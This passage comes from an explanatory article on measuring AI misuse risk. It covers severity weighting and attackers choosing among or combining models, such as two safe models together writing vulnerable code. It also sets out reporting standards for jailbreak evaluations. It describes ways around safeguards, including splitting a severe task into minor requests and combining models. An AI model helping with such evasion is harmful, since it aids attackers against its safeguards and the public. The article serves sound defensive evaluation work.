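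A single request may also help with several attacks. Linder and colleagues suggest averaging over them or using the worst case. If an answer could support three attacks that would each cause $1,000 of harm and one that would cause $1 million, the average is about $251,000 and the worst case is $1 million. An attacker can also split a severe task into many minor requests, in which case weighting each request separately would underestimate the danger.

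Another approach is to grade the answers instead of the requests. OpenAI did this in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), with a four-level scale that combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. A model trained to give partial, safer answers still failed on some malicious requests, but fewer of its answers were rated "High" and more were rated "Low". A compliance rate would not show this improvement, because it counts a mildly harmful answer the same as a very harmful one.

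### Attackers can choose their model

To describe the overall danger from AI models, evaluators have to combine scores from several of them. An average is misleading because attackers don't choose models at random. The ten threat scores on CyberDualEval average about 25%, but an attacker who picks the best model for the job gets 63.6%. If another company released a model that refused everything, the average would fall below 23% without making attackers any less capable. Averaging by company instead of by model gives just over 40%, because the two companies with closed models account for seven of the ten models.

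The highest score is only a lower bound on what someone can do with several models, since each may solve tasks that the others can't. The three open-weight models each completed about 60% of the risky requests. Using all three would barely help if they succeeded on the same requests, but if their successes were independent, at least one would succeed on about 94% of the requests.

The true figure is probably well below 94%, because models tend to fail on the same tasks. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) examined commercial systems for recognising images, speech and text, and found that they all failed on the same items more often than they would have if their failures were independent. When one system improved, only about 10% of the improvement came on items that every other system got wrong. Those systems were much simpler than today's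 agents, but evaluators could measure the overlap in agents' failures the same way, using a table of which model solved which task.

Even that table would leave out attackers who combine models on a single task. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that two older models together succeeded 43% of the time on a test of writing vulnerable code, while neither exceeded about 3% alone.

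For release decisions, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing each new open-weight model with what attackers can already use, and notes that most evaluations still don't do this systematically. The comparison also needs a fixed baseline, because if a rule allowed each release to add five percentage points to attackers' success rate, ten releases could add 50 points without breaking it.

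### What a published result must state

Since no formula suits every attacker, a published result should let readers replace the evaluator's assumptions with their own. Nguyen and colleagues list the records needed to reproduce a jailbreak study, and Maple and colleagues ask for the success rate of every variant tested, along with the best, the average and the union coverage. Recalculating a result for a different attacker requires at least the following:

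| What the evaluator states | What a reader can then recalculate |
|---|---|
| Model version, test date, safeguards in force and any fallback model | Which users the result applies to |
| The definition of success, and whether the rate counts requests or attempts | The result under a stricter or looser definition |
| The outcome of every attempt, in order, including work left behind by a refusal | Compliance, success given compliance, and success within a smaller number of attempts |
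| Tokens, prices and working hours for every run, including failures, and the rule for stopping | Cost and time per success at other prices and wages |
| The testers' skill, tools, preparation and any help from the developer | How closely the testers resemble the attacker in question |
| Results for the same tasks with the safeguards off, and for unchanged requests with the same number of attempts | The jailbreak tax, and what the jailbreak adds to simply asking again |
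| A severity rating for each task | The result with other weights |
| The grader's error rates and the variation between complete runs | A corrected rate and its margin of error |

Evaluators can publish all this without revealing a working jailbreak or exploit, by giving each one a code and reporting only its results.

A reader could then take a test in which experts made 100 attempts at each request and calculate how an equally skilled attacker would do with only three. But a test that stopped after three attempts gives little evidence about an attacker who makes 100, and a test with novices can't show what an expert would achieve. Evaluators should therefore test with the most capable attacker available and keep the records readers need to work out the results for weaker ones.
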